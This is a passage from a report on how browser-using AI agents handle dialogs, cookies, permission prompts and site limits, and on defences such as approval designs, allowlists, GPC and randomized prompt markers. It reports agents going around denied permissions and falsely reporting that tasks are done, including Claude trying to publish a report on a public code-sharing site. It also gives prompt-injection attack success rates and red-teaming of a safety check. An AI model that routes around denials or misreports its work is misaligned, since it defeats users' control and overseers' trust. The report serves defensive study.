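|---|---|---|
| Pressing OK on an "Are you sure?" dialog | One version of a framework | Identical within that version, but Playwright's default is the opposite |
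| Accepting cookies when the user hasn't mentioned them | The model, or the framework's standing instructions | All six models usually accepted on one framework |
| Clicking a misleading pop-up | The combination of model and framework | From never to always |
| Paying a total inflated by 20% | Something common to the models, or the test's shared instructions and tools | All five models paid every time |
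| Trying to solve a CAPTCHA | The company that hosts the browser | The same for all agents that keep Browser Use 1.0's default |

Which agents behave alike depends on the situation. Agents on the same framework form a monoculture in how they handle dialogs, but agents as a whole don't. With cookies and inflated totals, agents from competing companies may behave alike even if they share no framework code.

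That last kind of uniformity is the hardest to avoid. Ghanem lists several things AI systems can share, including training data, a parent model, training methods, and the tools and prompts around the model. Choosing a different company's model changes some of these, but companies often train on much of the same public text. They also train agents to finish tasks, which may be why so many agents treat a cookie banner as something to get past. If so, a developer could replace every visible part of an agent and still get the same behavior.

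High rates alone don't prove that the agents' behavior has a shared cause. Two unrelated agents that each accept cookies 90% of the time would make the same choice on 82% of sites by chance. Ghanem proposes a better measure for a pair of AI systems, one that writes software and one that checks it. The measure divides the rate at which flaws get past both systems by the rate expected if their errors were independent. A ratio above 1 means that they tend to fail on the same cases. Researchers could adapt this to agents by testing different combinations of model and framework on the same pages to see which changes lower the ratio.

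Diversity among agents isn't always better. Suppose 1,000 agents each encounter a dialog where pressing OK would delete something the user wants to keep. If all of them always press Cancel, nobody loses anything, but if half always press OK instead, 500 users do. A mixture of defaults makes it unlikely that every agent is wrong, but guarantees that some are.

Varying a routine's behavior makes little sense when developers know the right answer, because the routine would sometimes do the wrong thing, such as typing a password into the wrong website. Variation makes more sense for confirm dialogs, where no fixed answer is always right.

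## What would reduce the risk, and at what cost?

Developers can make agents safer without making them respond differently from one another. The easiest step is to let agents respond automatically only when the response is harmless, and to have them stop before they grant access, make a payment, or delete or disclose anything. A person or another system must then decide whether the agent should continue, and people who see many of these requests tend to approve nearly all of them.

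### One dialog, three policies

Suppose a user wants an agent to delete an old draft of a job application. The agent presses the delete button next to a document, and the site opens a confirm dialog with the text "Are you sure you want to delete this?", an example from Playwright's documentation for agents. Nous Research's Hermes has settings for the three main policies, which are to accept the dialog at once, dismiss it at once, or wait for an answer.

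| Policy | The agent picked the old draft | The agent picked the final version by mistake | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | The site deletes the draft | The site deletes the final version | Mistakes go through without a second look |
| Always dismiss | The draft stays | The final version stays | The agent can't finish, and may wrongly report that it has |
| Ask the model or the user | The site deletes the draft if the answer is OK | The final version survives if someone notices | The answer may be careless, wrong or too late |

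For deletions, dismissing is the better fixed rule, because a failed task usually does less harm than a lost document.

A less obvious weakness of asking the model is that it must rely on its record of what it clicked. The dialog refers to the document only as "this", and Playwright's other agent tools won't run until the model answers, so the model can't check the page first. A careful model could press Cancel, check the page and press delete again, though this takes a few extra steps. No published experiment seems to have compared these policies on the same tasks.

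agent-browser's rule of answering alerts automatically is easy to defend, because an alert has only one possible answer. Applying the same idea to everything else on a page is harder. A click that opens a menu and a click that buys a sofa look alike to the browser-automation library, so some program has to judge what each action would do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that used a Claude model to sort agents' tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting files. In simulations of a rule that blocked one kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous tools, so the error rates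 might be lower in ordinary use.

Framework developers can change these defaults for all their users. Some changes would have little downside, such as refusing notification requests instead of granting them. Browser Use granted them to look less like an automated browser, so refusing might get its agents blocked slightly more often. Changing a framework's code won't change a model's habits, however. Model developers would have to change those through training, since even a direct instruction to refuse cookies worked only partly.

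### Does asking the user work?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

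Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software was set up not to run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

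The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Using both the testers and the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product that includes the automated check, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The experiment also used coding commands, which are harder to read than most questions on a web page.

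Yan's experiment is more encouraging. Its 113 participants, none with a software background, each used one of three permission designs to supervise a simulated agent through a day of errands. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
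|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model reviews actions and refers some to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules did worst, although they seem the most natural way to avoid constant prompts. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Most people postponed the decision by choosing "ask", which accounted for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, participants approved two-thirds of them.

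Only 35 people used standing rules, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. The gap between standing rules and model review could be due to chance. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless. One was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and across the three designs, at least 84% of participants who saw that request approved it.

In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The experiments differ too much to isolate the reason, but Yan's had few prompts, and each described the action in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the idea that both matter. Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, actions ran without any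 prompt, in some cases because users had switched approvals off to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. So a framework should probably ask for approval rarely and state the consequence of the action, for example "This will permanently delete CV-final.pdf". But people can still misjudge clear requests, as when Operator's supervisors approved misleading designs.

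Asking for confirmation also requires someone to be there to answer. agent-browser can hold an action for confirmation, but it denies the action if no one answers within 60 seconds. This is safer than proceeding, but a user who starts a long task and leaves may return to find that it stopped soon afterward. Deployers, meaning the people and companies that run agents, have to choose between supervising the work and accepting such delays.

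*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to asking the user was review by a model that the user had little or no control over. Automated review avoids user fatigue, but it is itself a shared routine, so if it misses a dangerous action for one user, it will probably miss it for many others.

### Telling websites in advance

A browser can also send the user's privacy choice before a website shows a consent banner. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes Global Privacy Control (GPC) as a one-bit signal that a browser sends to every site it contacts. The signal is an instruction not to sell the user's personal information, share it with third parties or use it to target advertising elsewhere. The agent doesn't have to click anything, so the banner's design can't change the signal.

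California law requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to opt out of the sale and sharing of personal information. All web browsers must offer such a signal by January 1, 2027, according to *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026). On December 4, 2026, the state's privacy agency began the formal process of adopting rules that would name GPC expressly and require businesses to honor the signal before loading tracking technology used for sale or sharing (CalPrivacy, 2026). The public can comment until January 20, 2027.

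Elsewhere in the United States, the rules vary. Gilbert (2026) reports in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* that 23 states have comprehensive privacy laws and that more than half of them require or at least recommend that organizations respect such signals.

GPC doesn't remove the cookie banner, so an agent may still have to click something to reach the page, and that click could undo the signal. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), the signal overrides an earlier setting that let a business sell the user's data. But the business may point out the conflict and ask for consent. If the user consents, the business may ignore the signal for as long as it recognizes that user. If an agent's click counts as valid consent, an agent that habitually accepts such requests could cancel its user's opt-out on a site where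 the user is logged in.

Many companies also appear to ignore the signal. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reports that webXray visited over 7,000 popular sites from a California internet address for its audit. Tracking continued despite the signal in 86% of cases for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Google says the audit misunderstands its products, and Microsoft says some of its cookies are necessary for operations.

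The browser's location may matter too. MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026) reports that many businesses don't honor the opt-out signal when a visitor's network address appears to be outside the state. A Californian's agent may run in a hosted browser in another state, so a website could ignore a signal it would have honored from the user's own laptop.

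Framework developers and hosting companies could improve matters with little effort by sending the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal by default. The proposed California text requires signal providers to tell users clearly that it opts them out of the sale and sharing of their personal information, so developers would have to explain the setting. Regulators would have to make websites comply. According to webXray's engineers, small changes to the tracking code would be enough for compliance.

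Website owners can help by following Google's advice to stop using JavaScript dialogs, though the model must still answer whatever replaces them.

### Limits the model can't override

Code outside the model can block an action regardless of the model's output. agent-browser lets deployers list permitted websites and either block certain kinds of action, such as downloads, or require confirmation for them. Chrome also enforces its agent's site limits outside the model. Google says the functions that set these limits don't receive untrusted web content, so a page can't target them directly with prompt injection.

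The evidence for these limits comes mostly from how they work, not from experiments, and their developers acknowledge gaps. Zunic describes Browser Use's list of permitted sites as "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox". The list keeps the agent from opening other sites, but a permitted page can still exchange data with those sites in the background, and so can some of the code the model writes. Such lists can also contain errors, as ARIMLABS found in 2025.

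agent-browser's list covers most background traffic as well, which creates a different problem. Many websites load their images and scripts from other domains, and pages break unless the deployer lists those too. The software also refuses to combine the list with a browser profile that is already logged in, because pages might run before the limits take effect. A deployer who wants both the list and access to an account has to log in again through the tool.

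A list of permitted sites doesn't help when the harm happens on a site the user chose, such as the shop that inflated its total. Forbidding types of action is too broad for that case, because agent-browser puts all clicks in one category, so a deployer can't forbid clicks that make purchases without also forbidding clicks that open menus.

Narrower access limits the damage from mistakes that no rule catches. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends a separate browser profile for the agent, as does Copes. Tying a password to one website also narrows access, with little inconvenience to the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that Claude can't open some kinds of website and asks before visiting financial ones. The company acknowledges that its lists are probably incomplete.

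*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents typically try another route when a user denies permission, which can defeat the purpose of the denial. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check stopped it. A rule against an outcome is therefore stronger than a rule against one action, but outcomes are harder for software to recognize.

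All of these measures take work. Sandboxing isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic calls it safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. agent-browser can limit which sites an agent visits and which actions it takes, but the deployer has to turn those limits on. Its developers could turn them on by default, but they can't know in advance which websites each user needs.

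### Would random answers help?

If attackers benefit from predictable responses, developers could try making those responses less predictable. The precedent in ordinary software is address-space randomization, the random rearrangement of memory that the Air Force workshop recommended. Because the new addresses are secret, an attacker who wants to make a program jump to a particular piece of code has to guess where it is, and a wrong guess usually causes a crash.

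How well randomization protects a program depends on how hard the memory locations are to guess. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) studied a version for 32-bit computers. Their attack had only 65,536 possibilities to try and succeeded after 216 seconds on average. Choosing new locations more often would have made the attack at most twice as hard. They considered 64-bit computers the most promising solution because these have room for far more locations.

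A routine for handling interruptions contains no comparable secret. A confirm dialog has two answers, and the website can detect which one the agent chose. If a site shows an unwanted subscription offer to 1,000 agents, it gets 1,000 subscriptions if they all accept and none if they all refuse. If each accepts at random half the time, it gets about 500. If it repeats the offer to those that refuse, up to five times in all, about 969 will have accepted. The attacker doesn't need to guess anything, and a refusal doesn't end the attack as a crash might.

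An agent that randomly cancels half of all confirm dialogs would also leave half of honest users' requested deletions undone, and its developers would have trouble reproducing the errors. Shacham and colleagues note that address-space randomization, too, makes programs harder to debug and support. Random variation therefore makes the unsafe response less frequent but does not eliminate it, and it makes the safe response less reliable.

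Research on moving target defense, which continually changes a system to frustrate attackers, points to similar problems. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) cites a finding that one timing measurement could narrow down 45% of diversified software functions to a small set of candidates. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that such defenses are rare partly because systems must change faster than attackers adapt and a design for one system seldom suits another. It suggests AI agents could take over this work for conventional systems.

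No published experiment seems to have randomized how agents respond to interruptions. The closest tests involve the markers that separate a developer's instructions from outside text in a model's prompt. An attacker who knows the markers can copy them. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposed choosing the markers at random for each request.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) compared markers drawn from a fixed list with markers generated anew for each request. On Llama 3.3 70B, new markers cut one attack's success rate from 88% to 38% over 100 attempts. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same attack's success rate fell from 45% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Generating new markers took almost no computing time and didn't reduce the quality of answers to 100 ordinary requests.

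Randomization suits markers better than dialog answers, because changing a marker doesn't affect what the agent does for its user, while the answer to a dialog is part of the task. Even with unpredictable markers, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on both models, so randomization doesn't reliably stop a model from following text it should ignore.

### Repairs and pinned versions

Outside researchers often find the problems that developers then repair in shared code for everyone. Anthropic had Apollo Research attack its automated check, improved the check, and had Apollo test it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, however, the new version missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Reports don't always lead to repairs. OpenAI, for example, dismissed one from Ukani and colleagues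 about missing phishing warnings.

Projects that pin Browser Use to an exact version, as Zunic advises, get fixes only when their developers upgrade. But the pace of releases is a good reason to pin. Browser Use published nine releases, 1.0.0 to 1.0.8, between November 10 and 22, 2026, not counting trial versions. A project that installed each one automatically would have had little time to test any of them, and a bad release could have reached all its agents within hours.

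Pinning can also delay repairs to other developers' code. Browser Use 1.0.8 pins ten other packages to exact versions, including Pillow, which handles images. If Pillow's developers repaired a security flaw, Browser Use would normally have to publish a release with the new version, and each project would then have to adopt that release. As of November 22, Browser Use had published no release of its old 0.x design since October 26, so a project on 0.x that needed a later repair might have had to move to the redesigned version.

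Developers can pin a framework version and still learn about later fixes. agent-browser checks whether the version of Chrome it controls is out of date. If later releases fixed known security flaws, it displays a warning that says how many, but lets the agent continue. A framework could give the same warning about its own releases. The warning would help only if someone read it, which is less likely when agents run unattended.

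Such a warning would also miss many shared routines. A handler that accepts every dialog works as its developers intended, so it may never appear on a list of security flaws. Framework developers would have to announce a safer default as prominently as a security fix, or projects that pinned the old version would have little reason to upgrade.

Pinning a framework's version doesn't stop other things an agent uses from changing. By default, Browser Use 1.0.8 relies on a model and a browser hosted by the company behind it, which can presumably change both without publishing a new release. The company could then correct an unsafe response for every agent that uses these defaults, including pinned ones, but a bad change would reach them just as quickly.
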